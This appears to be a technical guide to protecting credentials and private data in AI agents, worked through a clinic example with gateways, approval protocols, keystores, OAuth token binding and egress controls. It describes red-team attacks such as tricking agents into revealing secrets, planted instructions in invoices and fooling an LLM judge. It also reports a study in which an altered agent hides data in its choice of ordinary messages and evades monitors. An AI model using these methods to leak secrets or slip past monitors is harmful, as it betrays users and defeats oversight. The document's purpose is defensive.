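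An agent without network access can still reveal secrets through its chat window. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how the company's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, took credentials this way from agents that could not send data out over the network. The team gave the agent ordinary-looking tasks that produced errors, pretended to discover that the errors involved a secret, and persuaded the agent to show it. The team also warns against putting secrets in environment variables if the agent can run commands, because a single command prints them all.

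### A gateway that adds the credential

To keep credentials out of an agent's reach, a system can add them to requests after they leave the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for AI agents in healthcare, places a gateway in a separate container next to each agent. The agent sends requests without a key, and the gateway adds the key, forwards each request to the outside service and returns the response. A compromised agent can still use the gateway but cannot read the key. The gateway also limits the rate, size and destination of the agent's requests.

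Commercial products already work this way. In Docker's sandboxes for agents, a proxy on the host checks whether an outgoing request matches a declared service, then determines which header to write and what value to put in it. The agent sees only a placeholder for the key.

Such a gateway prevents most of the failures in CredLeakBench because the gateway, not the model, controls which destinations receive a password. A look-alike domain is not on the list, so it receives no password, however convincing the page looks to the model. Kenney and colleagues tested this using Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code named a connection and completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated destinations received none. If the gateway also refuses to attach credentials to unencrypted requests, it prevents the fault that Claude Opus 4.8 readily accepted.

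A service may repeat the key in an error message, which the gateway would then pass to the agent, so the gateway has to search responses for the credentials it manages. The gateway also holds the key in its own memory, where an attacker who controls the host can read it unless the gateway runs in a protected machine of its own.

The gateway does not stop a compromised agent from using the mail account to send the attacker's messages. Kenney and colleagues therefore list least privilege, authorisation of each action and human approval among the work that remains after a vault is in place.

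### Reference IDs in place of private data

Unlike a key, an identity number has to go into a form or letter, but the agent can often put it there without seeing it. *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026) describes a trusted program on the user's side that replaces each private value with a placeholder before the text goes to the model. The model plans with the placeholders and uses them in its tool calls. The trusted program puts the real values back just before the tool runs, then hides them again in the tool's output. *SlotGuard* applies the same substitution to the transcripts of coding agents. Its placeholder for a file path still looks like a path, so the model can go on reasoning about it.

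Replacing secrets with placeholders protects them from the model and its provider, but protects them from a compromised runtime only if the program that makes the replacement runs outside that runtime. *SlotGuard* returns the real values to the local runtime, which is therefore part of its trusted computing base.

Some tasks require a calculation on the hidden value. *AOHP* (2026), an agent framework built into an operating system, has a vault that can format, compare and check hidden values for the agent. If the result is sensitive, the vault returns another placeholder. The protection depends on which results the vault treats as sensitive. If a compromised agent can ask whether a patient's hidden nine-digit number is larger than a number it chooses, it can find the whole number by binary search in 30 questions. Telling the agent whether two stored numbers match reveals little, but the vault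 must refuse or strictly limit comparisons with values the agent supplies.

### Approving one exact request

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, combine reference IDs with control over actions, and support the design with proofs and tests. They assume that the attacker controls the whole runtime, but trust four components outside it: a gateway, a data store, a policy engine that applies the owner's rules, and an executor that carries out approved actions. For the clinic's invoices, the protocol works as follows.

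1. The agent asks to open an invoice. The gateway puts the invoice in the store and returns a reference ID with a short summary, for example the supplier, the amount and the due date.
2. The agent proposes a payment that refers to this ID. The gateway adds the caller and the session, which the agent cannot choose, and writes the complete request in one fixed format.
3. The gateway computes a digest of that text, a short fingerprint that depends on a key the agent never sees. The policy engine checks the request against its rules and issues an approval that is valid for this digest only.
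4. The executor is the only component that can reach the bank. It computes the digest again from the request it has received, and checks that the approval is genuine, recent and unused, and that a person has confirmed it where the rules demand this. Then it replaces the ID with the real value and sends the payment.

Ma and Schmid call this sequence PREVIEW-COMMIT. If the agent changes the recipient after the approval, the digest no longer matches, so the executor refuses and returns a fixed message with a safe suggestion, such as saving a draft for a person to confirm. In a sample of 50 attacked tasks, the agent completed 70% without these suggestions and 86% with them, and no attack succeeded in either case.

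The reference ID is a random-looking string of at least 128 bits. It is neither a hash nor an encrypted copy of the invoice, so an attacker cannot recover the invoice from it. The store records who may use the ID, in which session, until when and for which destinations.

### What the proofs cover

One theorem about actions covers an attacker who can request approvals and submit anything to the executor. The attacker wins if the executor accepts a request that nobody approved, accepts one that differs from the approved version, or accepts the same approval twice. The attacker's chance of winning is at most the chance of forging the code that authenticates an approval, plus the chance that two different requests share a digest. With the standard functions SecureClaw uses, both chances are negligible.

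This approach requires the executor to be the only route to the outside service, and its record of used approvals must survive a crash. The fixed format must also include every field that can change the outcome. If the clinic's format left out the payment date, an attacker could take the approval for a payment due today and schedule the payment for next year.

A second theorem covers data when the agent receives reference IDs without summaries. If N IDs are in use and the attacker tries q guesses, the attacker's chance of reaching a stored value is at most q · N / 2^128, plus a negligible term for the way SecureClaw generates the IDs. With a million IDs in use, the chance that any of a billion guesses succeeds is less than 1 in 10^23. The theorem does not cover some metadata that the agent sees anyway, including the value's type and the policy engine's yes-or-no decisions. If the clinic's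 rules depend on the hidden value, each decision can reveal up to one bit of it.

### What the tests show

Ma and Schmid ran SecureClaw on three sets of test cases with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB) measure how often planted instructions lead an agent to take a harmful action. AgentLeak measures whether private data turns up in an agent's final answer, its messages to other agents or its shared memory. Faramesh, one of the defences they compared, checks actions but lets the agent read everything.

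| | No defence | Faramesh | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 31.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| ASB: attacks that succeeded | 91.7% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentLeak: attacked cases with a leak | 94.0% | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | 70.1% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

The Faramesh column shows why a builder needs both controls. Checking actions stopped every ASB attack but did nothing to protect private data, because the agent had already read it. Ma and Schmid also switched off the parts of SecureClaw one at a time. Without reference IDs, private data appeared in messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacked cases. With the IDs, it appeared in none, whether or not the executor's checks were on. Chance would produce a difference of that size about one time in twenty, so the comparison with Faramesh on 496 cases is better evidence.

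In a direct test, the executor refused all 25 manipulated requests, which included altered recipients, expired approvals and approvals from another session, and accepted 4 legitimate ones. The four AgentDojo attacks that succeeded used actions that the rules allowed, such as one with a recipient chosen by the attacker. The protocol guarantees that the executor performs what the policy engine approved, but a careless policy can still approve a fraud.

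This lowers ordinary task success on AgentDojo by about nine percentage points. Stricter designs lower it further. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, let no AgentDojo attack through but completed only 30% of the ordinary tasks.

How well the results hold for stronger models depends on the measure. Ma and Schmid repeated the full ASB test on four other models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and no attack succeeded, as expected, since the executor's checks do not involve the model. For private data, they ran only 50 cases on one other model, Claude Sonnet 4, and found no leak. Fifteen of the 16 leaks with gpt-4o-mini were in final answers, which depend on how the model behaves. AgentLeak's detectors examine the agent's output and may miss a value that the agent encodes in exclamation marks.

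### What the summaries still release

All of these scores come from the version with summaries, because many tasks are impossible without them. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, produce each summary. The rules keep up to eight items of any list and the first 512 characters of any text field. They also replace e-mail addresses, account numbers and web links with tokens that change at every reading, and remove markers typical of planted instructions.

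Ma and Schmid measured what gets through with 122 pairs of records that differed in one sensitive place. In 35 pairs the two summaries also differed, so the agent could tell the records apart. These differences came from the opening of free text, subject lines, the first items of lists, names written as plain text, and malformed identifiers. Differences in e-mail addresses, account numbers, links and anything beyond the length limits never showed in the summaries. Ma and Schmid point out that the resulting average of 0.287 applies only to these pairs and cannot be used to predict the result for another owner's records.

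Their third theorem uses this measurement to bound the attacker's advantage in telling two possible values apart. The bound is the sum, over all readings, of the difference between the two summaries, plus a negligible term for guessed IDs. With fixed rules, each difference is either 0 or 1, so a single reading that shows the difference brings the bound to 1, which guarantees nothing. If a patient's note begins with the diagnosis, the summary reveals the diagnosis to the agent. The 512-character limit does not protect short secrets either, since a 256-bit key takes only 64 characters in hexadecimal.

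The gateway must also identify which fields to protect. When Ma and Schmid made it miss 1% of the protected fields at random, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacked cases. When it missed 10%, they leaked in 65. An automatic classifier found 99.2% of the protected fields, but because one task contains many fields, it found all of them in only 879 of 996 tasks. When the gateway hid up to 20% of harmless fields as well, nothing leaked and the agent still completed more than 81% of the tasks. The clinic should therefore hide every field by default and release fields one by one.

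### Keys that never leave the hardware

SecureClaw's executor handles real values in ordinary memory. The owner can protect a signing key further by keeping it in a hardware keystore, such as a hardware security module (HSM), a smart card or the trusted platform module (TPM) in many computers. The device generates the key, signs with it internally and returns only the signature. Because the key is never in the server's memory, an attacker cannot extract it by planting an instruction, escaping from a sandbox or copying that memory.

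A hardware keystore still signs any request that arrives through a valid session, whether the request reflects the owner's wishes or an instruction that the agent picked up in an email. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem, in which a program with authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested agents that could call a keystore with no further checks, using planted text meant to get the wrong document signed. The attack succeeded in 18 of 108 trials across three models.

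Their remedy resembles PREVIEW-COMMIT, but the owner approves the document earlier. Before the agent reads any outside text, the owner computes a hash of the document to be signed, a short value that in practice no other document shares, and registers it through a channel the agent cannot use. The software in front of the keystore refuses to sign anything with a different hash. If the owner cannot know the document in advance, a person must approve each signature. With these checks on, none of 144 attacks succeeded, including 36 that tried to read the key. The checks blocked none of the 10 legitimate tasks the agents attempted. The attack tests used a software emulator of a keystore, though their functional tests also passed on a real TPM.

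Sambrook and Sovio also placed a language model in front of the keystore to judge whether each request fits the owner's instruction. The model blocked every attempt to substitute a file called "appendix_b.txt" for the expected "contract.txt", but none of 60 attempts when the substitute was named "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Only the hash comparison and human approval give a guarantee. Human approval becomes less reliable if the person sees too many requests, which is a reason to register hashes in advance wherever possible. Sambrook and Sovio's software holds only one hash at a time, so the clinic's bookkeeper would register each payment and have the agent sign it before registering the next, finishing them all before the agent opens the day's mail.

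With a keystore behind such checks, an attacker who controls the agent can get at most as many signed messages as there were approved requests. This is because each signature uses up one approval, and a sound signature scheme ensures that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot sign a new one. The keystore also chooses the random number in each signature, so the agent can no longer hide parts of other secrets there, as long as the keystore itself is genuine.

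How much the guarantee protects depends on how payments are approved. Sambrook and Sovio set a quota of 15 signatures per session in their tests. If the clinic's rules approved payments of up to $2,000 to registered suppliers without a human check, a dishonest supplier in control of the agent could collect $30,000 in one session. The bookkeeper's registered hashes would prevent this, because the agent could then make only payments the bookkeeper had already chosen.

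Two conditions are easy to break. First, the checked path must be the only path to the key, so the owner cannot sign by hand with the same key on a machine where the agent can run commands. Second, the machine running the checks must not be compromised, because the checks are ordinary software in front of the device. Sambrook and Sovio leave a compromised operating system out of their analysis. An attacker who controls the clinic's server could skip the checks and send requests straight to a keystore attached to it. The key would stay secret, but nothing would limit the number of signatures.

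### Secrets that the task requires the agent to read

Fairoze and colleagues see a fundamental tension in hiding private data from personal agents, because access to that data is what makes the agents useful. How much of it an agent needs to read depends on the task. A value can stay hidden if the agent only passes it along, but usually not if the agent needs its meaning to decide what to do next.

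| Secret | What the work requires | What the agent needs to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | A signature on an approved payment | The name of the key |
| Mail token | Permission to send a message | A placeholder |
| Identity number | Copying it into a form, matching two records | A reference ID |
| Diagnosis | Writing a referral, judging how urgent a message is | The diagnosis |

A narrow release is a middle option between hiding a value and showing it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) uses narrow releases to keep untrusted text from steering an agent's actions. A model may propose a value, but trusted code checks it and passes on only a value of a fixed type, such as a time interval or one choice from a short list, for one named destination. A gateway could restrict private data in the same way, and the 2^k bound would then limit the damage. An agent booking an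 appointment may need to know only which of eight appointment types applies, which reveals at most three bits of the patient's record. This does not help with a yes-or-no diagnosis, which a single bit reveals, or when the agent needs the diagnosis itself, as it does to write a referral letter.

The clinic can still limit how many such facts the agent holds at once. The gateway can restrict each session to the record of the one patient staff assign to it, and the runtime can start each session with an empty context and no notes from the last one. An attacker who takes over the agent during one referral then learns about one patient out of 500. Staff must make the assignment, because a compromised agent that could choose which records to open would request the rest. The gateway cannot protect a diagnosis the agent has already read, so only limits on what the agent can send out can keep it from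 the attacker.

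## Reducing what a stolen credential is worth

A gateway or a hardware keystore keeps credentials away from the agent, but some services work with neither, and an attacker may reach the gateway itself. A builder therefore needs to know how much a thief could do with a stolen copy of each credential. That depends on how long the credential works, what it permits, how often its holder may use it, and whether anyone else can use it.

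Many services offer these settings through OAuth, the standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The account's owner approves a request, an authorisation server issues an access token, and the program sends that token to the service with each call. Other services issue API keys, fixed strings that work until somebody cancels them. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls static API keys an antipattern for agents because anyone with a copy can use them, they usually stay valid for a long time, and they are hard to replace.

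### Lifetime, scope and rate

Suppose the clinic's agent reads patient records with a one-hour token, and the record system allows one call a minute and returns up to 20 records a call. A thief who copies a new token can read up to 1,200 records. If the theft happens at a random moment, the token has half an hour left on average, so the thief can read 600 records on average. The maximum is r · n · T, where r is calls an hour, n is records a call and T is the token's lifetime in hours, and the average is half of that. A five-minute token would cut the maximum to 100 records and the average to 50.

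The average loss applies to accidents, such as a token that turns up in a shared log. An attacker who can choose the moment will wait for a new token, so a builder should plan for the maximum loss. The maximum also depends on how the record system counts calls. If it allows 60 calls in each clock hour without spacing them, a token issued at 10:30 spans two clock hours, and a thief can make 60 calls before 11:00 and 60 more afterwards, which doubles the loss to 2,400 records. Counting calls over the token's whole life prevents this.

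A hospital with 100,000 patients might accept a loss of 600 records. The clinic has only 500 patients, so a thief can read every record in 25 calls, and one who steals the token at a random moment has a better than even chance of finishing before it expires. Limiting the token's scope protects the clinic better than shortening its lifetime. A token limited to the ten patients with appointments today exposes only their records, whether it lasts an hour or a week.

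A spending cap works like a cap on calls. A limit of $1,000 a day on METR's stolen key would have kept the three-week loss to about $21,000 instead of $600,000, although METR's own evaluations might have needed a higher limit.

The narrowest scope for a credential is a single operation. *AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults that answer an agent's request with a short-lived token for a single call. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues (IETF, 2026) recommends transaction tokens for requests that pass through several programs inside a service. Each token carries the details of one transaction, including the amount. A thief who finds an ordinary access token in a crash dump could use it to start a larger payment, but a transaction token fails if the thief changes the amount. Transaction tokens don't stop a compromised agent from requesting the wrong amount in the first place.

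### An attacker who stays

All of these figures assume that the thief copies one token and leaves. A short token lifetime limits only what an attacker can do after losing access, because an attacker who remains in the agent gets each new token when the agent does. An attacker who stays for S hours can read up to r · n · (S + T) records, because the last token can work for T hours after the attacker leaves. An attacker who stayed for three weeks, as METR's did, could read 604,800 records during the stay, whether the tokens lasted an hour or five minutes.

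Kasselman and colleagues treat each renewal as a chance to check the agent's software and surroundings before issuing the next credential. If the check covers the runtime, it can catch an attacker who has replaced the runtime, but not one who planted instructions in an invoice, because the agent that obeys them is running the same software the clinic installed.

A builder can limit how long an attacker controls the agent by issuing it a new token only when it starts from a clean copy, with an empty context and no notes from earlier sessions. An attacker who came in through an invoice then loses control at the next restart. The clinic also has to remove the invoice from the inbox, or the restarted agent would read it and follow its instructions again.

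### Binding a token to its holder

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which means the service accepts it from anyone. A bound token works only for a client that can prove it holds a particular private key.

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is an OAuth extension that ties a token to a key pair created by the client. The authorisation server writes a hash of the public key into the token. With every call, the client sends a small signed statement containing the call's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature against the key named in the token and rejects old or reused statements. A relay that copies the token from passing traffic cannot sign a new statement because it doesn't have the private key.

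Mutual TLS gives the same protection one layer down. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and in mutual TLS both sides present certificates and prove they hold the matching private keys. The token identifies the client's certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection opened with that certificate. Kasselman and colleagues point out that proxies and gateways often end one TLS connection and open another, which breaks the link between the token and the connection. If the clinic uses a gateway, the gateway should therefore hold the certificate.

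DPoP leaves two gaps that matter for payments. Its signed statement does not cover the body of the request, where the amount usually sits, so anyone able to alter the request in transit could change the amount. In the HTTP signature profile that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the signature also covers a digest of the body. An attacker in control of the agent could also have it sign statements dated hours ahead and use them later with a copied token. The service can prevent this by issuing a fresh random value and requiring the client to include it in the next statement.

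Binding a token to a private key achieves little if the key is stored in a file beside the token, because the attacker will copy both. If the key is in a hardware keystore, the attacker cannot copy it and can use the token only through the agent.

Requiring proof of possession also makes it harder for agents to share credentials. At a July 2026 meeting of WIMSE, the IETF working group on the identities of programs, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them. According to the IETF notes, every request then appears to the service to come from the parent. One participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. They would also have to share the key or be able to ask the parent to sign for them.

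For the clinic, sensible settings might look like this:

| Credential | Lifetime | Scope | Rate limit | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail token | 5 minutes | Sending only, to known addresses | 20 messages an hour | Key in the keystore |
| Records token | One session | The patient whom staff assigned | 1 call a minute | Key in the keystore |
| Key for the AI model | One day | Model calls only | A daily spending cap | Client certificate, if the provider accepts one |
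| Signing key | Until the clinic replaces it | Payments to registered suppliers | The bank's daily cap | Never leaves the keystore |

The signing key cannot expire every few minutes, because the bank has to register each new one. Its safety depends on the measures in the other columns and on the approvals that limit the number of signatures.

### Delegation that can only narrow authority

An agent often hands part of its work to another agent, which then needs some of the first agent's authority. Macaroons, a token design that Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, let a holder restrict a token without asking the service that issued it. They use HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key.

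Suppose the record system has a secret root key K and gives the clinic's gateway a macaroon with the identifier "clinic-7". The gateway needs to let a helper agent read one patient's record until 10:15.

1. The record system computes s0 = HMAC(K, "clinic-7") and sends the identifier and s0 to the gateway.
2. The gateway adds a condition and computes s1 = HMAC(s0, "patient 212 only").
3. It adds another and computes s2 = HMAC(s1, "before 10:15").
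4. The helper receives the identifier, the two conditions and s2, but neither s0 nor s1.
5. When the helper makes a call, the record system recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s2 and checks that both conditions hold.

The helper can add a third condition by computing HMAC(s2, condition). To remove the second condition, it would need s1, which it cannot work out from s2. Each later holder can therefore only narrow what the token allows. A condition can also require confirmation from another service, such as proof that the bookkeeper has approved the request.

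Narrowing the token protects the clinic from whoever receives the narrowed version, but whoever holds s0 keeps full authority. The gateway should do the narrowing, because a compromised agent could give the attacker the wide token instead. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its conditions ties it to a key. Any service that can check a macaroon knows K and can therefore make new ones. For this reason, *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, recommends macaroons for simple cases within a single organisation whose verifying services all trust one another. Public-key signatures avoid the problem because a service can check a signature without being able to make one.

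*AIP* explains that in OAuth only the authorisation server can narrow a token, and it does so when it issues one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that an exchanged token can list every party that acted along the way, so *AIP* goes too far in claiming that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain of authority. *Bounded Agents* instead criticises OAuth because nothing in it computes a smaller permission at each step. If the clinic's main agent, a helper and the helper's tool all hold the same permission, an auditor can see who acted from a complete record of the chain, but the record does not reduce what a thief can take from the tool.

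Permissions that have each been narrowed can still be dangerous in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets its holder read documents and send e-mail but cannot forbid combining the two to mail confidential data to an outsider. One answer is to give the two permissions to different programs. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) does this in a runtime for agents built at Amazon, where no process that can read private data may also send it.

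L3M is written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs, and it includes a proof that a new agent's authority never exceeds its parent's. This guarantee applies when the agent is created. If a parent later enlarges a child's authority, the change is limited by the parent's own authority but not by that of more distant ancestors. The proof does not cover changes made by a human. It also covers only L3M's own checks, not those of a bank or mail provider that accepts a broad token from whoever presents it.

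### Agent identity standards in late 2026

The building blocks for these settings, including OAuth 2.0, DPoP and mutual TLS, are finished and in use, but the standards for applying them to agents are still being developed.

The most developed draft at the IETF, by Kasselman and colleagues, describes how to combine existing protocols and defines no new one. It requires that every agent credential have an expiry time and that the model never have access to credentials. The WIMSE group adopted the work, and by September a working-group document had replaced the July text. IETF drafts can change at any time, so a product that claims to follow one should name the version.

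The OAuth working group's new charter, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), adds authorisation for automated agents, including those that act across several organisations. The IETF approved it on 4 June 2026. The group planned to submit the transaction token standard and OAuth 2.1, which combines the core rules and later security advice, for approval in December 2026.

The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a meeting held three days before the charter's approval. George Fletcher said he had counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, more than he could read, and Bjorn Hjelm complained that he saw many solutions but no agreement on the problem. Pieter Kasselman distinguished short-term additions to existing OAuth systems from changes that replace infrastructure and could take nearly a decade. Only the short-term additions can help a clinic that needs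 protection now.

Agreement on how agents should communicate is further off. At an IETF session on 23 July, participants voted 154 to 51 to form a working group, but 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. The organisers left authorisation to OAuth and WIMSE, according to the IETF's draft minutes (2026).

DeCock (2026), writing for the identity software company Duende, reports in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* that the IETF has approved a method for carrying a user's identity and permissions from one organisation's authorisation server to another's, which is on its way to becoming a proposed standard. He also describes an early draft for human approval, in which a bank refuses an agent's request for a $5,000 transfer and returns a signed description of it. A person approves that description through the authorisation server, which then issues a token for that operation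 alone. The bank decides what needs approval, and a compromised agent cannot show the person a different transfer without invalidating the signature. This resembles SecureClaw's approval of one exact request, except that the outside service makes the check.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), sets out ideas for a project to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. Galluzzo (2026) reported more than 600 formal responses and still described the project as planned in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk listed for a conference on 10 November.

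### Keys too large to send out

Expiry and binding work only if a service checks them, but anyone who has an encryption key can decrypt without going through a service. The bounded retrieval model, which cryptographers introduced in 2006, instead makes the key much larger than the number of bits an attacker can send out. It assumes that this number is limited, but that the attacker can run any program on the machine that holds the key.

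Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (2016), turned this idea into a practical way to encrypt data under a key shared by sender and receiver. To encrypt a message, the sender picks a random value R. A hash function turns R into a set of positions in the big key, and the sender reads the bits there. Hashing those bits together with R gives an ordinary short key, which encrypts the message. The sender attaches R so that the receiver can read the same positions. The big key takes a great deal of storage, but encrypting or decrypting a message reads only a tiny part of it.

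An attacker who has sent out ℓ bits about a k-bit key, before R exists, must then predict the p selected bits. Sending half of the key's bits unchanged would let the attacker get each selected bit right three times in four. A compressed approximation of the whole key does better, because at the same size it can be right about 89% of the time. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway proved that no strategy does substantially better. To a good approximation, the attacker's chance of predicting the whole selection is

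(1 − c)^p, where H(c) = 1 − ℓ/k

Here H(c) = −c · log2(c) − (1 − c) · log2(1 − c) is the entropy of a single bit that is wrong with probability c, and c lies between 0 and one half. The condition for security is thus that ℓ stays well below k, with p large enough for the remaining gap. For a chance of 1 in 2^128, the formula gives these values:

| Share of the key leaked | Attacker's error per bit | Bits to read per message |
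|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.6% | about 230 |
| 50% | 11.0% | about 760 |
| 90% | 1.3% | about 6,800 |

Suppose a program on the clinic's server encrypts the nightly backup with a 64-gigabyte key, and an attacker can send out 100 megabytes a day unnoticed. The attacker would need 320 days to extract half of the key, so if the clinic reads 760 bits of the key for each backup and replaces the key once a year, it should replace it a little sooner or read more bits. This protection depends on a limit on outgoing traffic, so the leak has to count against the same budget as everything else the agent sends.

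The big key protects only backups made after the attacker has left the server. While on the server, the attacker can compute the short key for tonight's backup and send out only that. They can do the same for every old backup, because R is stored with each one. After the theft, the clinic can keep using the same big key.

A large key doesn't protect against a host that can read all memory. The host's operator can copy the disk without using the agent's connection, so ℓ equals k, the error c falls to zero and the attacker's chance is 1 whatever the value of p. Making the key ten times larger only makes the copy take ten times as long. To stop this attacker, the clinic would have to split the key among several machines or use isolated hardware.

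### Revocation and replacement

Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. How quickly it takes effect depends on how services check tokens. A service that checks only a self-contained token's signature will accept the token after revocation until it expires. Checking the token with the authorisation server on each call makes revocation immediate, but adds a request and stops work if that server is down.

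A third arrangement sends a warning to every service when a session ends or a credential changes. The IETF draft requires services that receive this warning to stop relying on cached tokens and decisions. DeCock describes a profile that would make products from different vendors handle these warnings the same way. The OpenID Foundation maintains the profile and had scheduled its members' vote to end on 10 October.

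When agents delegate to one another, cancelling one grant may not cut off a compromised agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that revokes individual links between agents. An agent that several others share keeps its access as long as one independent path of authority remains. This avoids interrupting legitimate work, but if the clinic revokes the link from its mail agent to a compromised helper, the helper may still hold authority from the billing agent.

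Rotation replaces a credential with a new one. If the clinic issues new keys while the attacker can still read the server, the attacker gets those too, so the clinic should cut the server off and rebuild it from a clean copy before issuing new credentials. It should replace everything the attacker could have read, starting with whatever the agent uses to obtain other credentials. Replacing METR's keys would not have removed the access key that METR's attacker had added. Cancelling the signing key stops payments dated months ahead only if the bank checks the key again on the payment date.

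### Security before and after a compromise

With forward secrecy, data encrypted before a theft stays secret even if the thief has the current key. The clinic can get this for its backups by computing each night's key as a one-way hash of the previous night's key and then deleting the old one. It keeps the first key offline for restoring old backups. A thief who takes tonight's key can compute every later key from it, but no earlier ones.

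Protecting communication after a compromise is harder. In *On Post-Compromise Security*, Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt (2016) asked what guarantees remain when communicating with a party whose secrets an attacker already has. They found two cases in which security can return.

If the attacker could use the secret key for a while but never learned it, as with a key in a hardware keystore, new sessions can be secure again with the same key once that access ends. If the attacker learned everything, recovery requires a protocol in which both sides keep a secret state that changes from session to session, and at least one exchange in which the attacker does not interfere. During that exchange, the two sides mix new random values into their shared secret, which makes the attacker's copy useless. If the protocol relies only on a fixed long-term key, recovery requires replacing that key, since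 the thief can do everything its owner can.

Renewing the secret therefore works only if the attacker can no longer read the machine's memory or predict its new random numbers, and misses the exchange that renews the secret. An attacker who still holds the old secrets and controls the network could impersonate the clinic in that exchange and lock it out.

The clinic's bank uses a fixed signing key, so if an attacker has copied it, the bookkeeper has to register a new one. A signature from the old key can't show that the bookkeeper sent the request, because the attacker could have signed it. The bookkeeper has to register the new key through a channel the attacker does not control, such as a visit to the branch.

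## Limiting what the agent can send out

A clinic's agent that writes referral letters has to read diagnoses, so the clinic can protect them only by controlling what the agent sends. Any such control relies on every route out of the agent passing through one checkpoint that the agent cannot alter or bypass.

### A single checkpoint

The clinic's agent can send out data through more than its mail and payment tools. A web search sends the query to the search company. When the agent fetches a page, the site logs the full address, including anything the agent appended to it, and even looking up a domain name sends that name to outside servers. Every call to the AI model sends the context window to the provider. Data can also leave when a bookkeeper pastes the agent's reply into an e-mail, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M, their agent runtime at Amazon, does not control this.

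In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system in which the agent cannot open a network connection or start another program. It can call a few functions, such as one that sends a message, and fill in their named fields. A gateway outside the agent checks each field, holds the credentials, speaks the network protocols, pads messages to standard sizes and decides when to send them. The agent never gets a raw stream of bytes, because it could hide any other protocol inside one.

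AgenticOS is an architecture proposal, and in practice it is hard to find every path by which data can leave. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, added a checkpoint for outgoing messages to an agent runtime, but the checkpoint covers only their text. Interactive blocks and the delivery details around the text take other paths, which need their own checkpoints. The runtime also ignores crashes in add-on code so that a faulty add-on cannot hold up delivery. A filter that crashed would have let its message through, so Metere made a crash in an enforcing filter count as a refusal.

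Metere assumes an attacker who controls what the agent tries to send but not the runtime. An attacker who takes over the runtime could switch off the filters, so the clinic should run the checkpoint on a separate machine and close every other network path from the agent's server. The hosting company can still read the agent's memory.

### What a list of approved destinations misses

Many companies let their agents send only to a list of approved destinations. The list stops the clinic's agent from mailing a stranger, but the attacker may be a supplier on the list. An ordinary question about an invoice can then carry hidden data. Metere's examples of ways to hide it include characters that take up no space on the screen, Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, extra spaces, the order of the fields in a structured message, and the choice between synonyms.

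Stripping invisible characters with a filter doesn't stop an agent from leaking secrets through its choice of ordinary sentences. Pandey and colleagues demonstrated this with a small open model that reads incident reports and writes a short message assigning each incident to one of 16 routes. They altered the sender to draft up to 16 ordinary messages, hash each one, and send the first whose hash ends in the same bit as a private bit in the report. The receiver recovered the private bit in all 8,192 test rounds. The altered sender still named the right route 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the unaltered sender.

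Monitors that examined the structure or wording of the messages did no better than chance. A monitor that knew the selection rule ranked a batch of 16 altered messages as more suspicious than an honest batch 97% of the time. A second sender, which imitated the honest mix of messages more closely, delivered the bit in 97.7% of rounds, and the same monitor's score fell to 54%, where 50% is chance.

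Inspecting messages one by one will not solve this problem. The clinic can instead block messages that depend on protected data, or reduce the number of different messages the agent can send.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to every value the agent handles and computes a label for anything made from those values. A label can be the set of people who may read the value. For example, a patient's record might have the label {doctor, bookkeeper} and a supplier's contract the label {bookkeeper, supplier}. A text that draws on both gets the intersection, {bookkeeper}, because only the bookkeeper may read both sources. Before the agent sends the text, a policy check compares the label with the recipients and blocks the text from going to the supplier.

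Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a language model's output came from which parts of its input, so the safe rule is to give the output the combined restrictions of everything in the context window. Once the agent opens a patient's record, it can't send suppliers anything it writes in that session, even a question about a late delivery. The agent can do little useful work under this rule unless another rule specifies what it may release. Security engineers use the term declassification for the deliberate, recorded release of part of a protected value.

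*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that slows this build-up of restrictions. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context window has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to other tools. If the model needs to know something about the contents, a second model without any tools reads them and can answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The label records both the form of the answer and who may read it, so a policy can release a yes-or-no answer about a document and still refuse free text.

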